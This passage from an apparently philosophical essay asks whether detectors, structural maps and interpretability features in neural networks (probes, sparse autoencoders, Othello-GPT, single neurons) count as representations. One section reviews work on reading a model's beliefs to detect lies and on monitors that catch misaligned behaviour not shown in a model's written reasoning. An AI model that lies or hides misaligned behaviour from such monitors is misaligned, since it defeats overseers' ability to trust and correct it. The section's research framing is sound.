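| 10 degrees | 1 | 1 | run high |
| 20 degrees | 2 | 3 | run low |
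| 30 degrees | 3 | 2 | switch off |

The altered strip is more curved at 20 degrees than at 30, so the order of the curvatures no longer matches the order of the temperatures. But the thermostat can work just as well if a curvature of 3 makes the furnace run low and a curvature of 2 switches it off. It only needs each state to occur at the right temperature and have the right effect. A map scrambled in this way, they say, would be useless.

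This reply assumes a thermostat with a separate connection for each curvature. A simpler thermostat turns the furnace off whenever the curvature exceeds a threshold, say 2.5. With the ordinary strip, the furnace is on at 10 and 20 degrees and off at 30. With the altered strip, it is off at 20 and on at 30, the wrong way round, so the order of the curvatures does affect whether this thermostat succeeds. We could rewire the thermostat to fix this, but in principle we could also rewire the rest of a rat's brain to cope with a scrambled map.

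Morgan also turns one of Ramsey's examples against him. Someone might plant a tree so that it shades a certain spot at a certain time of day. They use the shadow's dependence on the position of the sun to get shade, not information about the sun. Ramsey concludes that using a detector is not the same as using it as a representation. But the length of the shadow also mirrors the height of the sun, so the example shows equally well that using a structural similarity isn't enough to make it a representation. Ramsey could add that the similarity has to guide behaviour towards the thing represented, but Morgan points out that Dretske already required this of detectors.

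Ramsey's standard for structural representation seems low. For him, a groove that steers a toy car along an S-shaped road is a structural representation because it has the same shape as the road. It is hard to see why the groove qualifies but the strip does not.

Morgan's conclusion that the notions of detector and structural representation are the same depends on a definition by the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. The definition requires that changes in what a structural representation represents causally influence the representation, so every structural representation is also a kind of detector. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't require this. They compare someone who finds their way by reacting to landmarks with someone who follows a satellite navigation system. The navigation system needs some contact with the outside world, but its instructions also depend on what is stored in it, and it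 could work out a route that nobody ever takes.

Morgan accepts that memory and imagination need more than detectors, but thinks that structural similarity doesn't supply it, because structural representations occur even in plants. Nirshberg and Shapiro also argued in 2021 that detectors and structural representations are on a par. They say that both depend on a correspondence between inner states and the world, and that they differ only in degree.

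### Facchin's argument that structural representations fail too

Facchin concludes that if detectors fail Ramsey's challenge and can satisfy all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, then satisfying the conditions is not enough to meet the challenge. One could instead conclude that detectors meet the challenge after all.

Facchin appeals to order in time to show that every detector exploits a likeness. Suppose a room warms from 10 to 20 to 30 degrees. The altered strip has to go through curvatures 1, 3 and 2 at the same times. If it went through 1, 2 and 3 instead, the furnace would be off at 20 degrees and running at 30. So the order of the strip's states must mirror the order of the temperatures, or the thermostat will fail.

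Shea has an example that seems to count against this. Suppose vervet monkeys have three alarm calls, and the calls for taller predators happen to be higher in pitch. The monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare the pitches, so they don't exploit the likeness between pitch and height. Facchin agrees about pitch, but says the calls must still come in the same order as the predators, or some of the monkeys will die.

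But this likeness in time adds nothing beyond the accuracy of the individual states. If each call occurs when its predator appears, the calls will automatically be in the right order. With place cells, an experimenter could in principle leave every cell firing in its proper place and change only which cells fire together when the rat is resting. Each cell would still be a good detector, but the rat would plan bad routes. We don't have to exclude likenesses in time, which Facchin thinks would be arbitrary. We need only ask whether the relations among the states make a difference that their individual accuracy doesn't explain.

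Facchin's best case for the other conditions is an imaginary smoke detector. Fires in its building also produce heavy fumes that stay near the floor, out of the detector's reach, and linger after the fire is out. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electrical charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing for a while. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes even though the two never come into contact. The engineer then adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms that there is a fire, which allows the device to correct false alarms.

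The capacitor now seems to meet all four conditions, but it only powers the alarm. Facchin argues that the timer can't have turned it into a representation, because the capacitor works exactly as before. This last step is weak, because what something represents can depend on what the rest of the system does with it. Ramsey himself says that driftwood on a beach becomes a map if someone uses it as one, even though the wood doesn't change.

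According to Facchin, Rupert suggested in a related 2018 proposal that detectors are representations when they contribute to intelligent behaviour as part of a system with distinctively cognitive processing. This would exclude firing pins, but Facchin reasonably objects that Rupert doesn't explain what makes processing distinctively cognitive.

Facchin also complains that nobody has given a good reason to require error detection. Bielecka and Miłkowski have since supplied one with their argument about learning from mistakes. They also cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every optimal controller contains a model of what it controls. The theorem doesn't help separate representations from detectors, since a good thermostat is a controller too. But learning from mistakes does distinguish the rat from the smoke detector. If fires began to produce twice as much of the heavy fumes,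 the capacitor would keep charging at the same rate and the alarm would stop too soon. A rat, however, can learn the new layout when its maze changes.

Ramsey's test may be too hard, but Facchin replies that other candidates may still pass it, such as the states that stand for numbers when a computer does arithmetic. Facchin denies, however, that a state passes just because its accuracy helps to explain success. A gun works more reliably the more closely the position of its firing pin matches that of the trigger, yet nobody concludes that guns contain representations. This is a real difficulty for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who explain exploitation in terms of what makes a system succeed. They can still say that the rat, unlike the gun, depends for its success on a whole pattern of relations and uses that pattern to choose among routes it has not yet taken.

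### A difference of degree

Artiga (2026) describes a field still divided between liberal views, on which detectors can be genuine representations, and stricter views that require something more sophisticated. The examples suggest that no single feature separates detectors from structural representations. Individual place cells are detectors, but together they form a map. The order of a strip's curvatures matters in one thermostat but not in another. The capacitor works for a few minutes after the fire has gone out, while a rat can apparently plan a route in its sleep. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski already accept that structural representations vary in complexity, in how flexibly the system uses them and in how far they can work without contact with the world. These scales seem to extend down to simple detectors, so the difference is one of degree, although it is very large between a firing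 pin and a rat's map.

The state that guides D.F.'s hand is probably more like the thermostat's. Her fingers open wider for wider blocks, so the order of the states seems to matter. But the dorsal stream mainly guides movements towards things that are present, and there is little reason to think that D.F. could use this state to plan.

Ward (2026) proposes the further condition that a directive state, which specifies what a system should do, is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. To the extent that the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream is an instruction to open her fingers a certain distance, it may not meet this condition either.

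Someone who holds the separation view can accept all of this, and their view is not undermined if a metal strip represents temperature in the same limited sense. But Ramsey objects to using the word "representation" so loosely. He imagines a scientist who announces that diseases are caused by representations, but means viruses and bacteria. The theory might explain diseases very well, but not by representations. Ramsey also thinks that nothing is a mental representation in the ordinary sense unless it is about something, and the separation view denies that unconscious states are about anything.

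This objection has a good answer in the case of the rat's map. The rat succeeds because its map matches the maze, much as a driver succeeds because a road map matches the roads, whereas a virus doesn't cause disease by matching anything. So even a notion of representation without aboutness can pick out something more specific than a cause. The answer is weaker for D.F.'s grip, because there is little to add once we have explained that the state responds to width and sets her grip accordingly.

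If this state isn't a representation even in the functional sense, that is a bigger problem for philosophers who think it is about the width in the full sense, because they can't then argue from its function to its aboutness. Burge would reply that the state shows constancy and so is not a mere detector, but Adams and Maher doubt that constancy is enough for representation.

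## Whether features found inside neural networks are representations

Interpretability researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network. They use this access to look for features, such as a direction in a language model's activity that corresponds to French text, and often say that the network represents the properties they find. Whether it does depends partly on what a detector or a map has to do to count as a representation. These networks allow experiments on that question that nobody could do on a brain, since nobody can record from every cell in, for example, D.F.'s dorsal stream.

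### How researchers find features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Between input and output, each layer of the network produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation vector. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and an activation vector is a point in a space with many more dimensions. A feature may be a single number in the list or a direction in that space, which combines many of the numbers.

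One way to find a feature is to decide in advance what to look for. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network registers that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They can run labelled sentences through the network, record the activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains why a good probe is evidence of information. Write $Z$ for the label, $h$ for the activation vector and $L$ for the probe's expected loss on new sentences, measured in bits. Then

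$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L.$$

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the subject's number.

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the activation vectors of the first. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into the activations $f_1, \dots, f_m$ of a large number of units. Each unit has its own direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its unit's activation, to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the standard version, which Enkhbayar (2025) describes in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, training minimises the average of

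$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where no $f_i$ is negative. The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few units are active for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a unit most and try to describe what they have in common.

For example, suppose that $x$ is $(3, 4)$ for a French legal document. An autoencoder with a "French" unit whose direction is $(1, 0)$ and a "law" unit whose direction is $(0, 1)$ can rebuild $x$ exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. But if it also has a unit with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, it can rebuild $x$ with that unit alone, at an activation of 5 and a penalty of only $5\lambda$. So training favours a special unit for French law, even though the other two units are enough to rebuild $x$.

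Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that some feature directions must then overlap, so reading one also picks up traces of others. This does little harm if the overlapping features rarely occur together.

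Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. These are, respectively, a vehicle and a content. A researcher might know which direction they have found but be wrong about what it represents, or know that a network represents the language of a text without knowing which part of its activity does so. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that networks may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, so there may be no single answer to what features are.

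### Harding's three tests

Harding proposes three tests for whether a network's activations represent a property. The tests draw on conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept, and each uses its own experiment.

| Test | What has to be true | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the activations carry information about the property | train a probe and try it on new inputs |
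| Use | the network uses this information to do its task | remove the information and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | an activation can be wrong about an input | on an input the network gets wrong, change the information to the true value and see whether the output improves |

A toy network shows why the first test is not enough. Suppose it sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and one of its layers contains just two numbers, $a$ and $b$. $a$ is $+1$ for favourable reviews and $-1$ for unfavourable ones, while $b$ is $+1$ for reviews in the past tense and $-1$ for reviews in the present tense. The rest of the network calls a review favourable whenever $a$ is greater than 0. A probe for tense will be right about every review because it can read $b$. But if we set $b$ to 0, no output changes. The layer carries information about tense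 that the network doesn't use, at least for this task.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they learned. It also cites evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the decoded information matters.

An intervention can also miss a feature that the network does use. Suppose the toy network has a third number, $c$, which is always equal to $a$, and calls a review favourable when $a + c$ is greater than 0. Setting $a$ to 0 leaves every verdict the same, although the network does use $a$. Harding's test avoids this error, because the intervention has to reduce what every plausible probe could read from the whole layer, including $c$. But Hu and colleagues point out that later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones.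 An intervention that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network doesn't use the feature.

The phrase "in the expected way" matters too. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove its information about whether the subject is singular, each word should have a probability of about 50%. If the model switches to "was", its performance may get worse, but we have probably disturbed something other than number. Harding therefore also requires the intervention to leave information about other properties roughly as it was. Nobody can check every other property, so in practice the evidence can only be stronger or weaker, not conclusive.

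To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving everything else alone, should raise the probability that the model gives to "grammatical". An experimenter can also change a correct representation to a false one and check whether the model makes the predicted mistake.

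*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third test on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding's account depends on the researcher's choice of a task, which is acceptable in an experiment but not in a general theory of representation. Harding relies on a chosen task deliberately, to avoid having to settle how a network's states could be about the world. This makes the tests easy to apply, but errors are then relative to a task, as at the second of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish.

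### Board states in Othello

Othello players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules. Yet they could use probes on the model's activations to determine whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. When they changed the activations so that the probes indicated a different board position, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal in that position.

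*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT as its main case study of probing, and concludes that if representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. The model also does well on Harding's other tests. The intervention shows that the model uses the information. It also causes predictable errors, because some moves that are legal on the altered board are illegal in the real game.

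It took longer to work out what the activations represent. Neel Nanda found that a linear probe did badly at reading "black" and "white" but well at reading "belongs to the player whose turn it is" and "belongs to the opponent". Given whose turn it is, the two descriptions contain the same information. But the second seems closer to the form in which the network uses that information, so it is a better candidate for what the activations represent.

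The network therefore has at least a detector for the state of each square, and it uses the detector's output. It is less clear that the 64 detectors form a map. They do so only if relations among the network's states mirror relations among the squares and the network uses this likeness. Changing one square at a time doesn't test this, because the network might have a separate set of connections for every line on the board, just as a thermostat can have a separate connection for each curvature of its metal strip. In that case, it wouldn't matter how the directions for neighbouring squares were related to each other.

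### Colours, capitals and coordinates

The most careful discussion of structural representation in language models is Williams's (2025) *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Structural similarities between networks and the world are easy to find. In one of his examples, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts that mentioned colours and compared the resulting activations with a standard map of the perceived similarities between colours. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had learned only from text.

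Williams says that this isn't enough, because the likeness might have no effect on what the models do. Neurons in a brain presumably differ slightly in colour, and their colours might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. He divides the question of whether a network exploits a likeness into two parts:

- Do relations among the network's states affect its processing?
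- Does its success depend on how well those relations match something outside it?

The best evidence on the first question comes from a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues of how a model names capital cities. They found that when the model answers "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, one of its layers adds a certain vector to the activations. Without this step, the model would answer "Poland". Adding the same vector while the model was processing China pushed it towards "Beijing", and adding it for Somalia pushed it towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers.

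Williams suggests, somewhat speculatively, that the network may work out the vector from an example in the prompt. To use invented numbers, suppose France is at $(2, 1)$ and Paris is at $(3, 4)$, so the step from country to capital is $(1, 3)$. If Poland is at $(5, 2)$, the same step leads to $(6, 5)$, and the network gets the right answer if Warsaw is there. Now suppose an experimenter moves Warsaw to $(9, 0)$ and adjusts the final layer so that $(9, 0)$ produces the word "Warsaw". The model can still produce the word, but the step from Poland no longer leads there. If the network works this way, getting the right answer depends on the relations among the points as well as on the individual points. This dependence distinguishes a map from a collection of detectors, so the network would have a simple structural representation.

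But it may not be a representation of countries and cities. People write "Warsaw" near "the capital of Poland" much more often than "Kraków". The network's states could mirror this pattern in text, and match the political facts only because the text does. This is like the small animal whose cell fires at predators and at other looming shapes. The pattern in text is like the looming shape, because it is what the network receives, and the fact about Poland is like the predator.

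Williams thinks that whether a model's features are representations depends partly on how developers trained it. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków tomorrow and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. In a later stage, developers often train the model further using people's ratings of its answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Williams argues that only this later stage gives the model the task of getting facts right.

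One might object that the facts matter in the first stage too. People write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, so this fact helps explain why training rewarded "Warsaw", much as the presence of danger explains why diving helped beavers. Williams can reply that training would have rewarded a false answer just as much if most people had written it. He also allows that a model might represent real geography as a step towards predicting text, for instance by starting from the correct capital and then changing the answer to suit a character who is bad at geography.

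Experiments could help to decide whether features represent text or the world. Yida Chen and colleagues found directions in two models that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. Pushing the activations for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that the experimenters did not test whether the directions represent patterns in text instead. That would require cases where those patterns don't match the geography. For example, writers may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. One could then change the activations to fit the geography better or to fit the text better, and see which change helps the model more. Chen and colleagues also scored the models on whether their answers were true, although neither model had gone through the later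 stage of training. By Williams's standard, they should have measured how probable the answers were.

### Are features stable units?

These cases start with a property that researchers chose. Autoencoders raise the further question of whether the units they produce are part of how the network works.

Feature splitting is one reason for doubt. In the example of the French legal document, a larger autoencoder had a reason to add a unit for French law. If it does, the "French" unit may not activate on French legal texts, an effect researchers call absorption. A still larger autoencoder might divide French law into contracts and crimes. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for people who assume a network has one true set of features. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which division is correct, and different ways of dividing up a network may likewise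 suit different purposes. That attitude is reasonable for an engineer, but if the choice of vehicles depends on a researcher's purposes, it is harder to say that each vehicle has its own content regardless of who is studying it.

Training the same autoencoder twice also gives different results. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values shared as few as 30% of their features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained three autoencoders with 8,192 units each on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. These autoencoders had no penalty on activity and kept only the $k$ most active units for each token. The researchers counted a unit as stable if both other autoencoders had a unit with nearly the same direction.

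| Units active at once ($k$) | Units active often enough to study | Stable units, as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Stable units usually responded to the same tokens as their counterparts, so the matches were not just accidents of geometry. Even in the best case, about a third of the units did not reliably reappear. It may be better to look for stability in wider spaces than in individual directions, since Hu and colleagues cite a finding that the wider spaces containing unstable features recur from one autoencoder to the next.

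Even a feature that people find easy to describe may be a poor detector. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, and checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that scored very well for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor texts do not explain these failures, since human judges could not tell 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

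These misses raise the disjunction problem in another form. If the "French" unit represents French text, its failure to activate on a French contract is an error, but not if it represents French text on subjects other than law. The autoencoder's training gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions, because the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations using few active units.

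With thousands of units to choose from, some will also seem to match any given property by chance. Enkhbayar took 512 of the most active units in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and tested which were relevant to whether film reviews were positive. He compared each unit with an artificial copy that had the same correlations with the other units but no connection of its own with the reviews. 129 units passed, with a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 10% on average, or about 13 units. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but this goes too far, because a unit may really respond to dates, for example, and be irrelevant to whether someone liked a film.

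More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. So a good score on those tests does not establish that an autoencoder has found anything the network itself uses.

### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. He denies that networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily. The best-known confusing neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. It seems to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to newsroomamerica.com's report on the essay (2026). Cammarata blames most of the confusion in InceptionV1 on its design and on weak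 tools. He says that with a better design and the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

Evidence from language models is similar. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In one test, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

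In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though it would look like an arbitrary mixture if we considered only what makes it fire.

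What this neuron represents can depend heavily on one's theory of representation. If a state represents whatever it responds to, the neuron represents something like "a certain program or a certain evangelist". On a theory like Millikan's, a state represents what has to be the case for its effects to be useful, so it is more natural to say that the neuron represents that the next word is "John". This content is neater, but it is about text rather than a person. The neuron's state could also be an instruction to produce the word, as the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream could be an instruction to open her fingers.

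Neural networks may still be hard to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, using the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, taking positive and negative activations separately. Even if that is correct, knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing how thousands of them produce an answer together.

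As vehicles, neurons have the advantage of being parts of the network itself, so they don't depend on how someone trained an autoencoder. They still have to pass the same tests as any other feature.

| Case | Carries information | Network uses it | Structural representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense in the toy review network | yes | no | no |
| Squares in Othello-GPT | yes | yes | not tested |
| Colour words | yes | not tested | likeness only |
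| Countries and capitals | yes | some effect in 63% of cases | plausible, but perhaps of patterns in text |
| City coordinates | yes | yes | plausible, but perhaps of patterns in text |
| Typical autoencoder feature | often, with misses | needs a separate test | no evidence |
| The "John" neuron | yes | makes "John" more likely | no |

### What follows if a feature passes every test

Suppose researchers find a set of features in a network that carries information about where cities are, and that matches geography better than it matches any pattern in text. Suppose also that the network uses this information, and that researchers can produce and correct particular errors by changing the features. This would be better evidence of representation than anyone has for the state that guides D.F.'s hand, because nobody can edit that state so precisely.

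Mendelovici and Bourget could accept that these features represent the locations of cities in the sense that matters to science. They would deny that this makes the features about cities in the way a conscious thought is, since every test concerns tracking or functional role. If the network is not conscious, on the strong thesis none of its states is about anything. If it is conscious, one would still have to find out whether these features are among its conscious states. Harding's tests can't establish this and weren't meant to, since Harding says they concern only subpersonal representations. Searle would go further and treat talk of what the features represent as a figure of speech.

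A philosopher who thinks that aboutness consists in tracking and functional role should draw the opposite conclusion. Training can give a network's states functions, as natural selection and learning do for an animal's, and a state with the right function can be about a city whether or not anything is conscious. Anyone who argues on these grounds that D.F.'s dorsal stream is about the width of a block will find it hard to deny that the network's features are about cities. They could say that the network lacks something else, such as contact with cities other than through text, or a body whose survival depends on getting things right. Burge can more easily treat the two cases differently, because his argument relies on perceptual constancy and a network that receives only text perceives nothing. Morgan and Piccinini could accept that the features are representations but deny that these are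 distinctively mental, which is also their view of representations in plants.

The experiments favour neither side, but they put some pressure on philosophers who accept unconscious intentionality in people and are reluctant to accept it in software. These philosophers have to say which further condition the software fails to meet. The separation view treats the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream and the network alike, provided that neither is conscious.

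### Reading beliefs off a model's internals

Some researchers hope to detect lies by comparing what a model says with what it believes. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's belief. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly to new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later built better datasets and showed, by intervening on activations, that some of the directions such probes find affect a model's outputs.

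A probe for truth can easily pick up something else, such as whether people accept a statement. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 statements in a dataset are either true and widely accepted or false and widely rejected. A direction that tracks only acceptance will classify 95% of the statements correctly as true or false. Only the other 50 can distinguish it from a direction that tracks truth, so researchers need to vary truth and acceptance separately, as Pohl and colleagues recommend for ripeness and colour.

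Even a direction that tracks truth may not be a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes four criteria for belief-like states, including that the state be accurate and that the model use it. They think a state can meet the criteria to different degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to call it a belief. The criteria partly correspond to Harding's, though Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate test for misrepresentation redundant for their purposes. One could add Stich's point that beliefs combine freely with one another. If a direction affected a model's answers to true-or-false questions but not its plans or inferences, it would resemble a stored rule of grammar more than a belief.

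Contents also have to be distinguished from attitudes. Williams and colleagues point out that believing the house is on fire is very different from intending to make it true. A probe that finds this proposition in a model's activations does not show which attitude the model has, if it has either. On the usual philosophical definitions, a lie requires an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, and deception requires an intention to cause a false belief. So a mismatch between a truth probe and a model's answer does not prove that the model lied, because the model could be playing a character or the probe could be wrong.

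Someone who holds the separation view has a further reason not to call a network's internal state a belief. On Mendelovici's account, even a person's standing belief is only a disposition to have certain conscious thoughts, and a network that is never conscious has no such disposition. The state could still resemble a belief in its causes and effects, and someone who defines beliefs that way could call it one.

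This disagreement need not delay work on monitoring. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to practical safety work, such as catching misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. A monitor for false answers is useful if it catches most of them without too many false alarms, whether or not the model has beliefs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers can measure this performance without deciding whether a neuron is about harm. But a company that reports its model knew an answer was false is claiming more than a probe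 detection, and it should at least show that the model used the information in other ways that a belief would explain.

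## What representations without intentionality can explain

If the states that guide D.F.'s hand are not about anything, scientists may lose part of their explanation of how she picks up a block. Whether they do depends on what calling a state a representation adds to the explanation, and Nicholas Shea, Frances Egan and Noam Chomsky disagree about that.

### Getting the hand to the block

D.F. has to move her hand to the block as well as open her fingers to the right width. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), describes a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise of how the brain does this. First the brain works out where the hand is, using signals from the muscles and joints. It then subtracts the hand's position from the target's position, which gives the movement the hand has to make. Finally it converts that movement into changes in the angles of the joints. If $\theta$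 stands for the joint angles, $h$ for the hand's position, $t$ for the target's position and $d$ for the difference, the steps are

$$h = f(\theta), \qquad d = t - h, \qquad \Delta\theta = g(d, \theta).$$

Shadmehr and Wise assign the three steps to networks in the posterior parietal, premotor and primary motor cortex. The brain gets $t$ from the retinal image and the direction of the eyes and head, and it repeats the calculation until $d$ is zero.

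Take a simplified arm that slides across a tabletop, with an upper arm and a forearm each 30 centimetres long. We can measure positions in centimetres to the right of the shoulder and in front of it. (The actual theory measures them from the eyes, but the subtraction works in the same way.) With the shoulder at angle $\alpha$ and the elbow bent by $\beta$, the hand is at

$$h = \big(30\cos\alpha + 30\cos(\alpha+\beta),\; 30\sin\alpha + 30\sin(\alpha+\beta)\big).$$

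Suppose the block is at (26, 45). The table gives the calculation for three starting postures.

| Shoulder and elbow at the start | Hand's position $h$ | Difference $d$ | Shoulder turns by | Elbow turns by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90° | (30, 30) | (−4, 15) | 30° | −30° |
| 60°, 60° | (0, 52) | (26, −7) | −30° | 0° |
| 30°, 120° | (0, 30) | (26, 15) | 0° | −60° |

All three movements end at the block, though no two of them turn the joints in the same way.

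Suppose the person puts on prism glasses that make the block look 10 centimetres further to the right. The brain's state for the target is now the one that normally occurs when a block is at (36, 45). From the first posture, the subtraction gives (6, 15) instead of (−4, 15), and a quick reach ends 10 centimetres to the right of the block.

### Shea on success and failure

Shea accepts that scientists could in principle explain any reaching movement without mentioning content, by describing how light hits the retina, cells fire, muscles contract and the arm moves. He thinks that to justify talk of content, we need only show that it gives us a better explanation, even if we could do without it.

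Saying that the firing pin in Ramsey's gun represents that someone has pulled the trigger explains nothing more, because it only relabels one link in a fixed chain from finger to bullet. Reaching for a block is different. Many different retinal images can put the brain into its state for a target at (26, 45), depending on where the eyes are pointing, and many different movements can take the hand there. A list of all these chains would leave out that the state corresponds to the block's position in every one of them. Shea calls this "bridging", because the explanation connects the state directly to something at a distance, across all the different routes between them.

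On Shea's theory, a state has content only if it helps a system perform a task function. A task function is, roughly, an outcome that the system can bring about in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped to establish. The state must also correlate with something relevant in the world or belong to a set of states whose structure mirrors it, and the system must use that correlation or structure to produce the outcome. The states that guide grasping meet these conditions. According to Shea, the magnetic bacteria that Dretske discussed don't meet them, because the bacteria only line up with the magnetic field, as dead ones also do, and so don't reach low-oxygen water robustly enough.

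If the states have contents of this kind, their accuracy explains why a reach succeeds and their inaccuracy explains why it fails. Shea also points out that errors should spread in a particular pattern. With the prism glasses on, the state for the target is wrong, and so are the states for the difference and the change in joint angles, which depend on it. The state for the hand's position should still be right, at least at first, because the brain calculates it from the joints. So contents let us predict which states will be wrong and in what direction.

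In a reply to Rupert, Shea says that catching a falling child and stabbing someone in the heart can both be successes, so "success" here doesn't imply approval. He agrees that meteorologists don't explain successes and failures, and thinks this difference is part of what makes representational explanation special.

None of this involves consciousness, so the separation view can adopt the whole account. Shea describes these states as having a kind of aboutness, but the explanation of the reach would be the same if he didn't. One could also drop the word "content" and speak only of correlations, functions and so on. Shea replies that this would be more complicated and would hide the fact that these features tend to occur together, so that finding some is evidence of the others.

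If defenders of the separation view adopt Shea's account, they accept that contents exist whether or not anyone finds it useful to ascribe them. They then can't dismiss the inaccuracy of an unconscious state as a figure of speech, and must explain why being accurate or inaccurate isn't enough for aboutness. They also accept that content depends on history. A swamp duplicate of D.F. would at first have no contents in Shea's sense, though he thinks it would acquire them as it learned from its surroundings. They can accept this more easily than Millikan can, because they can say that the duplicate's conscious experiences are about things from the start.

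### Egan on mathematics and gloss

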